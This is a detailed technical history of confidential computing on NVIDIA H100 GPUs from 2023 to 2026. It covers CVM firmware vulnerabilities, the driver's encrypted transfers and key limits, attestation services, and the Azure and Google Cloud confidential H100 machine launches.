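- In August 2024 AMD reported three firmware vulnerabilities in SEV-SNP on Milan and Genoa, one of them high-risk.

- On 18 February 2025 Google installed a security fix for SEV-SNP on its N2D machines. Five weeks later it told customers that the fix might slow their work down, by an amount that depended on the program.

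- In October 2025 Google began to address a vulnerability in AMD's newest processors, Turin.

- Google reported further vulnerabilities in TDX firmware in February 2026, in SEV-SNP in April and in TDX firmware again on 11 August.

Google also warned in July 2026 that, from August, SEV-SNP machines might start more slowly and perform differently because of security updates and a move to a new guest kernel. It expected to resolve the problem by November. Machines with SEV or TDX were not affected. Google's confidential H100 machines use TDX, which was the subject of the two 2026 bulletins.

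## NVIDIA's driver and firmware, July 2023 to April 2024

The patched kernels let an H100 owner start a CVM with a GPU attached. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the CVM, then had to set up an encrypted connection to the GPU's firmware and send all data and commands over it. NVIDIA released this software for trials in July 2023 and for production seven to nine months later, depending on which of the company's dates one uses.

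Much of the H100's firmware comes in the driver package, including the files loaded by the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor that manages the GPU's resources. NVIDIA can therefore update this firmware along with the driver, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The GPU's boot firmware is stored on the card and has its own version numbers, so an H100 owner has to keep both it and the driver up to date.

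### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a customer wants to load a model's weights onto the GPU and get answers back.

1. The host's administrator turns on confidential mode with a command to the GPU, and the setting takes effect at the next reset. The customer cannot do this from inside the CVM. An operator whom the customer doesn't trust therefore has to switch on the protection, and the customer has to check afterwards that it is on.

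2. The GPU starts its control processors one after another. The first, the Foundation Security Processor, checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before letting the GSP start. The GSP then checks and starts a third processor, SEC2, whose tasks include verifying signed commands.

3. The driver and the GSP open a session using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices. In a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with a private value of its own. Both arrive at the same secret, which someone who recorded the exchange cannot work out. The CVM also has to check the GPU's certificate, because an impostor in the middle could otherwise carry out a separate exchange with each side.

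4. Both sides derive their working keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out. Each of the eight copy engines has separate keys for the two directions, and separate pairs for the driver's traffic and the customer's programs.

5. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM, a standard method that produces the encrypted data and a short tag. Anyone who changes the data without knowing the key will almost certainly make the tag invalid. The software copies the data and the tag into the bounce buffer.

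6. A copy engine fetches them, checks the tag and decrypts the weights into the protected part of the GPU's memory, which can take up about 90 per cent of the total.

7. The GPU computes on the readable data at full speed. A copy engine then encrypts the results with the key for the opposite direction and writes them to the bounce buffer, and the software in the CVM checks and decrypts them in private memory.

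The GPU also needs commands, which an ordinary driver writes to memory that the GPU can read directly. The host could read or alter that memory, so in confidential mode the driver has to encrypt the commands as well. But the GPU cannot decrypt the first encrypted command until it receives an instruction to start decrypting.

Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA solved this in the part of the driver that manages memory shared between the processor and GPU. The driver first sends SEC2 a few signed, unencrypted commands that contain no secrets. These set up 16 channels inside the GPU's protected memory, each of which can decrypt further commands and pass them to a copy engine. If the host alters the first commands, the signature check fails. The host can stop the GPU from working by doing this, but it could also do so by cutting the power.

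The session lasts only as long as the driver stays loaded. An ordinary NVIDIA driver shuts the GPU down when no program is using it, but in confidential mode this would destroy the session keys. The GPU won't open a new session until it has reset and erased its memory. Nertney therefore told developers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a customer might have to reload the whole model after the last program exited.

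### Off, on and developer mode

The H100 has three confidential-computing settings, which the host can set separately for each GPU in a server. In "off" mode the GPU works like any other H100. In "on" mode all the protections are active. The GPU also disables JTAG, an interface that engineers use to examine chips, and lets the server's remote-management controller read only general information about the card's health.

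The developer mode from early access, which NVIDIA calls "devtools", keeps encryption on but leaves the performance counters on too, so a dishonest operator could try to put a customer's GPU into it. NVIDIA (2024) wrote in its notes for the production release that a GPU in developer mode clearly reports that mode and fails attestation, so a customer who checks will notice.

In "on" mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can mark it after a successful check, but users can also mark it by hand, so a GPU that is accepting work may not have passed attestation. In developer mode, the GPU is marked as ready from the start.

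### Why keys have to change

AES-GCM combines each key with an initialization vector (IV), a number that must be different for every message. From the key and the IV it generates a stream of bits S and combines it with the message P by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, to give the encrypted message C. If a system uses the same key and IV for two messages, it generates the same stream twice:

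C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An eavesdropper can therefore combine the two encrypted messages to remove the encryption, leaving a mixture of the originals. If one original is predictable, the eavesdropper can work out the other. Reusing an IV also helps an attacker forge valid tags.

NVIDIA avoids this by using the IV as a counter. The driver and the GPU each keep a copy and increase it after every message. If the host records a message and sends it again, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the current counter value, and the tag doesn't match.

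NVIDIA warns in its production notes that when the IVs run out, transfers will fail, the application will crash, and the user must restart the CVM. The notes do not give the length of the counter. NVIDIA's IVs are 96 bits long, and a counter that used all 96 bits would never run out in practice, but systems that use counters usually reserve part of the IV to identify the channel. With a 32-bit counter, for example, a channel sending 10,000 messages a second would run out in about five days.

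A key also wears out with the amount of data it encrypts, even if no IV repeats. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. In this use it never produces the same block of the stream twice under one key, whereas a truly random stream would occasionally repeat a block. An attacker who collects enough data can detect the difference. By a standard estimate, the attacker's advantage over pure guessing after σ blocks is about

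σ² / 2¹²⁹

At 4 gigabytes per second, the H100's approximate limit in confidential mode, a year of encryption under a single key would cover about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ blocks, and an attacker's advantage would still be only about one in eleven million. For most customers, this was more a question of meeting cryptographic standards than a practical danger, and crashes from an exhausted counter were probably the bigger problem.

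Key rotation, which replaces the keys while the CVM keeps running, solves both problems. The production release lacked it, as the early-access software had. In February 2024, NVIDIA listed rotation as missing and again told users to restart the CVM to get new keys.

NVIDIA added key rotation later. Its August 2025 release notes excluded only Protected PCIe and the newer Blackwell GPUs, so by then the feature apparently worked for a single H100. Customers can choose the "attacker advantage" at which rotation should take place, within the upper and lower limits in NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*.

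### Three dates for one release

NVIDIA's production release has three possible dates:

- **22 or 23 February 2024.** NVIDIA's release notes carry the month, and its guides the day. Nertney dated the production edition of the deployment guide for Intel servers 22 February, and the AMD edition 23 February. The history in Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, also gives 23 February for the production edition of the white paper.

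- **6 March 2024.** In a blog post about version 12.4 of CUDA, NVIDIA wrote that confidential computing on Hopper, the H100's generation, was "now available for general access".

- **25 April 2024.** NVIDIA published a separate announcement of general availability. The announcement itself carries no date in its text, but the blog index, NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, supplies one.

All three refer to the same software, CUDA 12.4 with the r550 driver. A company that followed NVIDIA's technical documents could have started building a production server in late February, two months before the April announcement. Azure took seven months to make its confidential H100 machines generally available if counted from February, or five if counted from April.

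NVIDIA's account of the work between early access and production is brief. In April it mentioned performance improvements and "security hardening" of the driver, without details. The version history in Nertney's deployment guide gives a rough record of what changed before and after:

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | 1.0 | Early access |
| 30 August 2023 | 2.0 | Second early-access release, with instructions for containers and Intel TDX |
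| 22 February 2024 | 3.0 | Production release |
| 9 July 2024 | 4.0 | Intel instructions closer to what mainline Linux could accept |
| 25 February 2025 | 5.0 | Several GPUs; revised instructions for patched Intel software |
| 15 May 2025 | 6.0 | One guide for AMD and Intel; standard Ubuntu 25.04 hosts |
| 17 June 2025 | 6.1 | Corrected links |
| 7 January 2026 | 7.0 | Blackwell GPUs |
| 6 April 2026 | 7.1 | Changed terminology |

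Nertney published nothing new for almost six months before the production edition. NVIDIA probably did most of the hardening during that gap, though a guide records changes to the instructions rather than to the code. Of the next three major revisions after February 2024, two dealt mainly with processors and host software, and the other combined Intel changes with support for several GPUs. For a single H100, NVIDIA's driver was therefore ready well before the standard host software.

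The guide also shows that the number of supported hardware and software combinations grew slowly. In February 2024 Nertney explained that NVIDIA supported only a few specific combinations because vendors were "currently split in their tested-and-supported environments". Nertney kept that explanation almost word for word in the April 2026 edition.

### What the production release left out

Like early access, the production release supported only one GPU per CVM. NVIDIA warned that assigning more would "produce undefined behavior". The release also allowed only 18 CUDA contexts on the GPU at a time (a context is roughly one program's session on the GPU), because the H100 has a limited number of secure copy channels.

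The bounce buffer caused several other limits. CUDA programs often speed up transfers with pinned memory, which the operating system keeps at a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly. In a CVM, this data has to go through the bounce buffer, so many programs still run, but more slowly. A program that tries to register already allocated memory for direct GPU access gets an error. NVIDIA listed twelve of its own sample programs that would not run because they used pinned memory or were video applications.

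In confidential mode, the production release supported tracing with Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for finding performance bottlenecks, and could save a report after a GPU crash. It did not support cuda-gdb, which lets a programmer pause a GPU program and examine it step by step. Developers could still debug the same code with confidential mode off, but that would not help with faults that appeared only when it was on.

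Many restrictions remained in August 2025. NVIDIA still allowed only one GPU per CVM in this mode, though it called the limit temporary. The release did add support for running several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. Before that, NVIDIA's supported configurations presumably let the owner of an eight-GPU server use only one GPU at a time in this mode.

The notes divide the other restrictions into those that NVIDIA considered incompatible with confidential computing and those it might lift later. The incompatible functions included:

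- **GPUDirect RDMA**, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the main processor. Large training jobs use it to connect GPUs in different servers. The firewall around the H100's memory exists to block this kind of direct access, so the feature could hardly have worked in 2024 either.

- **Host memory registration**, the function that already returned an error in 2023.

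- **Copies between ordinary memory and CUDA arrays**, which store data in a special layout for images and similar data. The GPU may have to rearrange the data during the copy, and the secure copy operation does not support that. Language models seldom need these functions, but image-processing programs often do.

- **Sharing memory with graphics software** and other resources outside the protected environment.

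NVIDIA said it might later enable the Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs run on a GPU at once, and the standard CUDA function for timing GPU work. It might also restore compatibility between different versions of CUDA and the driver, which normally lets customers run a newer CUDA program on an older driver. Without that compatibility, they have to update the driver too, and attestation of the new driver fails until NVIDIA publishes reference measurements for it.

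In an operations guide published that November, NVIDIA (2025) repeated some of the CUDA restrictions and listed Nsight Systems as blocked in confidential mode. It also recommended a newer version of OpenSSL, the encryption library the CUDA driver uses, to speed up transfers through the bounce buffer.

### When the bounce buffer slows the GPU down

The H100 computes on unencrypted data, so the delays in confidential mode come from moving data in and out of the GPU and from encrypting the commands and signals that coordinate the work.

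A server might alternate between two models with 14 billion weights each, running each for 10 seconds before loading the other. At two bytes per weight, each model is 28 gigabytes. Loading one takes about 0.4 seconds at the H100's normal peak of 64 gigabytes per second, and 7 seconds at the 4 gigabytes per second that NVIDIA gave for confidential mode. Loading and running each model therefore takes 17 seconds instead of 10.4, or 63 per cent longer. In practice the difference would be somewhat smaller, since ordinary transfers rarely reach the peak speed.

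If the server instead keeps one model in GPU memory, it only has to transfer questions and answers. A question of 2,000 words is about 12 kilobytes, which takes three millionths of a second to transfer even at the lower speed. The fixed time needed to encrypt and submit each piece of work matters more. It adds little to a long calculation on a large model but can noticeably slow a small model that finishes each step quickly.

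Gu and colleagues found a fixed delay of this kind when they timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP on an H100 in confidential mode. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time regardless of size, because the request accounted for most of the delay. The time rose clearly only at 4,096 bytes. They did not time transfers of a customer's model or data, or compare the results with an H100 in normal mode.

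The newer Blackwell GPUs have a similar overhead. NVIDIA lists the delay in submitting work securely as one of two possible causes of slower AI responses on them. It says they run at up to 98 per cent of normal speed in confidential mode, but this is the manufacturer's best-case figure and does not apply to the H100.

### What outsiders could check

Most of this design is closed. NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver's kernel modules, but not of the GPU's firmware or of the part of the CUDA driver that runs inside customers' programs. Gu and colleagues added their own recording code to the kernel modules and ran them on a server with H100s and AMD processors. They tested r550, the driver version used in the production release, and the later r570.

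To test the firewall, the researchers wrote a program that acted as a malicious host and tried to read all of the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million four-byte fields. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 per cent. The firewall hid nearly everything, but the researchers could not tell what the remaining fields were for and asked NVIDIA why the host needs them.

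The researchers also found information leaking through the bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the content of its messages to the GSP, but not their headers or the table of their addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find the table by searching the shared memory for a page that contains its own address. The headers show which messages are active and how long they are, so an attacker can often guess the type of command. The timing of transfers also reveals something about their size.

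Another weakness is that the host could alter the signal SEC2 sends when it has finished erasing memory. The signal is unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The researchers could not find out why NVIDIA designed SEC2 this way. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

None of these experiments recovered a customer's data or a model's weights. The results support NVIDIA's main claims about encrypted transfers and restricted access, but the researchers could not test every step. They intercepted OpenSSL calls from the closed part of the CUDA driver to see which keys it used, but could not see how it starts a customer's program on the GPU. They say their description of that step is speculative. They also could not determine how the GSP checks SEC2's firmware, or which processor produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents name SEC2, while a 2023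 presentation indicates the Foundation Security Processor.

Gu and colleagues' slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference still listed proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to studying the system. A cloud provider could run similar tests before offering the H100's confidential mode to customers, but it had no access to the closed code, so it had to wait for NVIDIA to fix any faults there.

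## Attestation services, 2023 to 2026

NVIDIA's driver encrypts everything it sends to the GPU, but this protects a customer only if the device is a genuine GPU in the right state. A dishonest operator could attach a real H100 in developer mode, one running old firmware with a known flaw, or a program that imitates an H100. Red Hat (2026) therefore lists four conditions for bringing a GPU inside a CVM's protection: hardware support, confidential mode, an encrypted link and attestation before use.

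### From nonce to key

A talk for NVIDIA and Microsoft by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, laid out most of the check, and later documents from NVIDIA and Intel fill in the rest. It runs as follows:

1. The customer's key server, or a verifier working for it, picks a random 32-byte number called a nonce and sends it to the CVM. The GPU has to include the nonce in its report, so the operator can't reuse a report from last month, when the GPU was properly set up.

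2. Software in the CVM passes the nonce to the driver, which requests a report from the GPU. The report contains measurements of the GPU's fuses, its boot firmware, the firmware that came with the driver, and settings such as the firewall. It also records whether confidential mode is off, on or in developer mode. The GPU signs the report. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the signature depends on the chip's built-in private key, which no software can read.

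3. The verifier checks the GPU's certificate chain, in which each certificate vouches for the next, from NVIDIA's root certificate down to the individual GPU. It then uses the GPU's public key to check the signature on the report, and compares the nonce with the original.

4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online certificate status service (OCSP) whether NVIDIA has revoked any of these certificates, as it might if someone had extracted a chip's key. This request has its own nonce, so an attacker can't substitute an old answer.

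5. The verifier fetches two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for the driver version and one for the boot firmware version. It checks NVIDIA's signatures on both and compares the expected measurements with those in the report.

6. The verifier issues an overall pass or fail, with the result of each check.

7. If the GPU passes, software in the CVM marks it as ready for work.

8. The key server sends the decryption key for the model's weights to the CVM.

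The key server rarely checks all the evidence itself. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the key server forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which can send parts of it to NVIDIA or Intel. If every check passes, the CVM gets a signed token and exchanges it for the key.

The customer's main safeguard is to withhold the key until attestation succeeds, because the GPU doesn't enforce the check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after attestation succeeds, but in Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's sequence the driver opens the encrypted session before attestation. According to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of Google Cloud's H100 machines by the security company CENSUS, the GPU's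 report also omits the ready state, so a remote key server would not detect that a user had manually marked an unchecked GPU as ready.

### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

NVIDIA offers two main ways to run the attestation check. Its local verifier runs in the confidential virtual machine (CVM), and its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) runs the same check in NVIDIA's cloud.

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
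|---|---|---|
| Work done in the CVM | Collecting the evidence and checking it | Collecting the evidence |
| NVIDIA services that must be online | RIM and OCSP | NRAS, RIM and OCSP |
| What a distant key server receives | A result from software in the CVM | A token signed by NVIDIA |
| Whom the key server must trust | NVIDIA's certificates and RIMs, and the software in the CVM | NVIDIA's certificates and RIMs, and the people and software running NRAS |

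NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local verifier still needs two of the company's online services. In a data centre without an internet connection, the revocation request times out and the check fails. For such sites NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores RIM and OCSP data on the customer's premises, but access requires an agreement with the company, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The customer also has to decide how long to accept a stored OCSP response, because NVIDIA may have revoked a certificate in the meantime.

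NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents the remote method as the most secure. A compromised CVM could falsely report that a local check had passed, but it cannot forge NVIDIA's signature on the token from a remote check. NRAS itself runs in a protected, attested environment. However, NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, and an outage at NRAS stops new checks.

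Customers could avoid relying on either the CVM's result or NRAS by collecting the evidence in the CVM and verifying it on their own computers. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a tool, nvattest, that can save the evidence to a file and check it in a separate step.

NVIDIA discourages running the local verifier on its own in production and instead recommends its attestation software kit, which supports both methods. It also offers a research and development version of its attestation services, but the terms forbid using that version in production.

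### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

A GPU can pass all of these checks and still be in the wrong machine. Suppose an attacker runs a server with a fake GPU and owns a genuine H100 in another building. When the customer's nonce arrives, the attacker forwards it to the real H100, which returns a fresh report with a valid signature. A key server that checked only the GPU's report would then send the key to the attacker's unprotected server.

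The customer therefore also needs evidence from the CPU. AMD and Intel processors can sign measurements of a CVM's starting state (Intel calls the signed document a quote). With further measurements of the boot process, the customer can check that the CVM loaded approved software, and can then rely on that software to request the report from the GPU that is actually attached.

The GPU's report doesn't cover the GPU driver, which runs in the CVM. Although NVIDIA publishes a "driver" RIM, CENSUS explains that the measurements are of the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. A tampered driver could therefore interfere with the encrypted session even if the GPU's firmware was genuine. Google tells customers to turn on Secure Boot, which makes the CVM refuse any GPU driver that its Linux distributor hasn't signed.

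CENSUS linked the CPU and GPU evidence by hand during Google's private preview, in a test it published in April 2025. The customer's program sent a nonce to a server program in the CVM, which created a certificate and put the nonce and the certificate's fingerprint in the CPU's quote. After the quote passed verification, the customer's program used that certificate to open an encrypted connection to the same CVM, then requested the GPU check and uploaded its work over that connection. The server program chose the GPU's nonce, so the customer had to rely on the CPU evidence to know that the GPU's report was fresh.

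Some of the CPU evidence was hard to verify independently. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quote-signing program from its source code and got an exact match, but found no official way to do the same for the TDX module. Google supplied a tool for checking the CVM's firmware but did not supply the firmware's source code. Customers could compare measurements of the TDX module and the firmware with the vendors' values, but could not confirm what the code did.

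The link also fails if an attacker can forge the CPU's evidence. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which the attacker forges this evidence and then uses a valid report from another GPU. This works because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular CVM.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for combined attestation results on Azure. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), in its May 2026 version, includes an optional field for whether the parts are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The customer should release secrets only if the verifier has established that all the parts are trusted and bound to each other. Kostal and colleagues also assume that nobody adds a GPU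 after the check and that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. The second assumption would rule out many large models. The draft was still a working document in July 2026, when they published a revision that replaced many Azure-specific field names with more general ones.

### Services that combine the checks

Intel was the first to offer a combined check as a finished product. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in July that Intel and NVIDIA planned to spare customers from dealing with two separate services by using Intel's attestation service, then called Project Amber and later Intel Trust Authority.

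Intel's service became generally available that September, but only for CPUs. That same month, *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon et al.) gave the first half of 2024 as the target for H100 support. NRAS was still in early access. Intel's release history (Intel, 2025) dates the H100 beta to June 2024 and general availability to September 2024.

Intel checks the TDX quote itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS. It then verifies NVIDIA's signed response and includes it in its own token (Intel, 2026). One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce may expire during a long delay. Customers can replace the call to NRAS with a local verifier, but the verifier still needs NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP data.

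A combined service gives the customer another company to trust. CENSUS advises customers to compare Intel's token with the original quote rather than accept the result alone. During its tests, CENSUS found an apparently innocent bug in the service and reported it to Intel.

Intel's combined check was of little use in the largest clouds at first. It worked with TDX, but in September 2024 the only confidential H100 machines on general sale at a large cloud were Azure's, which use AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Intel's support for SEV-SNP on Azure was still a preview in May 2025. CENSUS found that compatibility problems also prevented the combined check from working on Google's TDX machines in April 2025.

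Microsoft planned a different approach for Azure, which checks CVMs with its own service, Microsoft Azure Attestation. Azure gives each CVM a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to record what they have loaded. AMD's security processor measures the layer that contains the virtual TPM, so the customer can trust its records. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud showed how a program in the CVM could add the GPU's measurements to those records, so that a customer could check both the CVM and the GPU from one set of evidence. When Azure opened its H100 preview on 15 November 2023, Microsoft told customers in *Preview* (2023) that they could request attestation inside the machines before releasing keys.

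Among ordinary CVMs, Google Cloud Attestation covers only those with the older AMD SEV, according to Google's guide as of September 2026. Google's H100 machines use TDX, so customers have to check the TDX quote with their own software or through Intel, and check the GPU separately.

Google Cloud Attestation does support TDX in Confidential Space, a more restricted product in which several parties can share data with a program they have all approved. In a July 2025 security review, NCC Group (2025) tested TDX attestation there with Google's and Intel's services. Google made Confidential Space generally available with the H100 on 29 April 2026 and added Intel as an independent verifier on 20 May, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*.

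NVIDIA's descriptions of NRAS differ on what evidence it checks. Its article on hardware-rooted security, which covers Blackwell GPUs, describes NRAS as checking the GPU's report together with measurements from the AMD or Intel CPU. The introduction to the NRAS documentation mentions only evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs and platforms. Customers who need the CPU checked should therefore confirm that NRAS does this for their processor.

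### Effect on the launches

Attestation probably delayed the H100's confidential machines less than the kernels and the driver did. NVIDIA's first trial release, in July 2023, already included local verifiers, the attestation software kit and a tool for fetching RIMs, so customers could check a GPU as soon as they could use its confidential mode. The verification tools may have contributed to the wait before July 2023, since NVIDIA was still promising them that spring.

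Intel's combined check became generally available in the same month as Azure's H100 machines, but Azure could not have been waiting for it, because those machines use AMD processors. Google did not wait for it either, and opened the public preview of its H100 machines on 25 April 2025, the day CENSUS added a note to its report that the check was not working there.

Confidential Space is the most likely case of a delay. Google previewed H100 support for it around July 2025, when the ordinary confidential H100 machine became generally available, but took another nine months to finish it. Google has not explained the gap, but adding a GPU probably required more work on the attestation checks than it did for an ordinary CVM, because Confidential Space uses attestation to decide which programs may receive the data.

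### When attestation stops working

Attestation can also fail on a product already on sale. On 14 July 2025 Google Cloud announced that remote attestation had not worked since 20 June on CVMs running Ubuntu 25.04 or SLES 15 SP7, a version of SUSE's Linux for businesses. The problem affected both SEV-SNP and TDX, so it would have included H100 machines using either one. Google told customers to go back to Ubuntu 24.04 or SLES 15 SP6. It gave no cause and had listed no fix in its release notes up to September 2026.

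In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP reports from version 3 to version 4. Google warned that programs written for the old format might fail to read the new reports. Users of Google's software library could fix this by updating it, but customers with their own programs had to adapt them to AMD's specification. The CVMs were as secure as before, but a key server that could not read their reports would not have given them keys.

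The GPU check has had problems too. Google warns in its guide that the check may fail because one measurement, at index 9, doesn't match the expected value. The customer then has to stop the CVM completely and start it again, since restarting from inside the guest doesn't help. Google and NVIDIA were still working on a fix in September 2026. Five days after the H100 version of Confidential Space became generally available, Google reported another fault, also remedied by a restart, in which the system wrongly rejected the GPU driver installation.

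Customers also have to keep their firmware and driver versions compatible. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, boot firmware, driver and confidential mode, and the status of the RIM for each. One status is CERTHOLD, apparently short for "certificate hold", which in certificate standards means a temporary suspension. If NVIDIA suspended the certificate behind a RIM, a GPU could start failing attestation even though nothing on the server had changed.

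Once an owner has installed firmware 1.8.0 on an HGX board, which carries several GPUs, NVIDIA does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. When CENSUS tried driver 565, which is newer than the 550 version in NVIDIA's guide, the guest's kernel crashed. A new driver may also need a new verifier, because NVIDIA requires version 2.5.0 or later of its local verifier for the r580 driver.

These failures mostly affect customers when they start or restart a machine, because a CVM usually goes through attestation only once, before it receives its keys. A model already in GPU memory can keep serving requests while NRAS is down or a report format has changed. But if the CVM restarts during the failure, or the customer adds machines to handle more traffic, the key server will not release the key and those machines cannot decrypt the weights. The customer then has to wait for a fix or accept a machine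 that has not passed attestation.

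## Azure and Google Cloud open H100 confidential machines, 2023 to 2025

By late 2023 NVIDIA had released a driver and attestation tools for the H100's confidential mode, though only for trials. Cloud providers still had to connect them to their own hypervisors and servers before customers could order a confidential machine. Microsoft finished this work for Azure in September 2024, and Google Cloud finished in July 2025. Both launched a virtual machine with a single H100, although their largest ordinary H100 machines had eight.

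| Milestone | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary eight-GPU H100 machines, GA | 7 August 2023 | September 2023 |
| Confidential machine announced | 15 November 2023 | 10 April 2024 |
| Preview by invitation | Sign-up from 15 November 2023 | October 2024 |
| Public preview | Apparently none | 25 April 2025 |
| GA | 24 September 2024 | 31 July 2025 |

### Two previews by invitation

Microsoft announced its preview of H100 confidential machines at its yearly Ignite conference on 15 November 2023. NVIDIA wrote the same day that the machines were "coming soon to private preview", so customers could sign up but could not yet use one. *New innovations in confidential computing from Azure at Ignite 2023* (Bhatia, 2023) called a new TDX machine without a GPU a "public preview", but called the H100 machine only a "preview", for which customers had to sign up.

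Three months later, customers still had to sign up for the preview, according to *Preview Confidential AI with Ubuntu Confidential VMs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs* (Loutfi, 2024). Ubuntu 22.04 was then the only guest system that worked on the machine. Anyone Microsoft admitted before late February 2024 must have tested with pre-production software, because NVIDIA had not yet released its production driver. Azure seems to have gone directly from this private preview to general availability.

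Google has given two dates for its preview. Lugani and Porter (2024) announced the product on 10 April 2024 in *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* and promised a private preview "later this year". Google later added an editor's note to the post dating the preview to October 2024, but Google Cloud's release notes list it under 25 April 2025.

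Both dates are probably right, because customers needed Google's approval to use the machines during the first six months:

- On 2 October 2024, Young and Lugani (2024), in *Announcing new Confidential Computing updates for even more hardware security options*, went through Google's latest confidential products without mentioning the H100. If the preview had already begun, Google was not advertising it.

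- On 27 January 2025, Young and Kolga (2025), in *Privacy-preserving Confidential Computing now on even more machines and services*, wrote that the machines were available in preview "today", but directed readers to a sign-up page.

- On 27 March, Huang (2025), in *Ubuntu Confidential VMs Now Available on Google Cloud A3*, told interested customers to contact Canonical.

- CENSUS described its tests, published in April 2025, as part of a private preview.

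In an undated post on Google's developer forum, *Confidential VM with H100 GPU blocked*, a user reported having GPU quota and choosing a supported machine type, but being unable to create the machine because an "experiment flag" was off for that project. The user concluded that Google had to add the project to a list of approved projects.

October 2024 is therefore the best estimate for the start of the private preview, and 25 April 2025 for the start of the public one. The October date fits Google's original promise of a private preview in 2024. On 22 May 2025, *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI* (Lugani and Haridas, 2025) announced the preview without asking anyone to sign up.

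### One GPU per machine

Azure calls its machine series NCCads H100 v5 and sells it in one size. Google's machine type is a3-highgpu-1g, which customers can also rent with the confidential mode off.

| | Azure NCCads H100 v5 | Google a3-highgpu-1g |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | One H100 NVL, 94 GB | One H100, 80 GB |
| Processor | AMD Genoa | Intel Sapphire Rapids |
| CVM technology | SEV-SNP | TDX |
| Virtual processors | 40, each a full core | 26 |
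| Main memory | 320 GiB | 234 GB |
| Hypervisor | Hyper-V | Google's own, based on KVM |

The number of processor cores matters more than usual on a confidential machine, because the processor encrypts everything that goes to the GPU. Microsoft gives each Azure customer 40 whole cores. On Google's Intel machines, a virtual processor is normally one of two threads that share a core, so a customer's 26 virtual processors amount to about 13 cores. Extra cores help only if the software spreads the encryption across them.

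GPU memory limits the size of the model. Confidential mode can protect about 90 per cent of that memory, or roughly 85 gigabytes on Azure's card and 72 on Google's. At two bytes per weight, a model could have up to about 42 billion weights on Azure or 36 billion on Google Cloud. The practical limit is lower because the GPU also needs memory for the text it is processing.

Microsoft's advice to customers reflected this limit. In *General Availability*, Hande (2024) recommended the machine for running, fine-tuning or training "small-to-medium sized models". The examples included OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the language models GPT-2, Falcon and Llama 2. The versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights fit easily. The largest, with 70 billion, fits only if the customer compresses it to about one byte per weight.

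By November 2026 much better small models were available, but the machine's limit on model size had not changed. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, an independent price listing, shows three recent open-weight models that fit on the machine without compression. They have 27 to 33 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in the largest models.

Azure's main series of ordinary H100 machines, the ND H100 v5, is for much larger jobs. Each machine has eight GPUs with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory. Customers can combine machines into clusters with thousands of GPUs, according to Fierce Sensors' *Azure previews scalable VMs using Nvidia H100 GPUs*. An NVIDIA InfiniBand network connects the machines so their GPUs can exchange data quickly.

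Azure's confidential machine has no InfiniBand network. CloudPrice lists it without RDMA, the direct memory access that InfiniBand clusters depend on. NVIDIA's confidential mode also prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly. In September 2024, developers could therefore train and serve very large models on Azure's ordinary machines, but could do neither on the confidential one.

Azure also sells a closer non-confidential counterpart, the NC H100 v5, with the same 94-gigabyte GPUs. It was already in public preview in one region when Microsoft announced the confidential version. The NC H100 v5 comes in two sizes, while the confidential version comes only in the smaller one. The larger size has 80 virtual processors and 640 gigabytes of main memory. NVIDIA described the NC H100 v5 series as having a pair of H100s joined by NVLink, with 188 gigabytes of memory between them.

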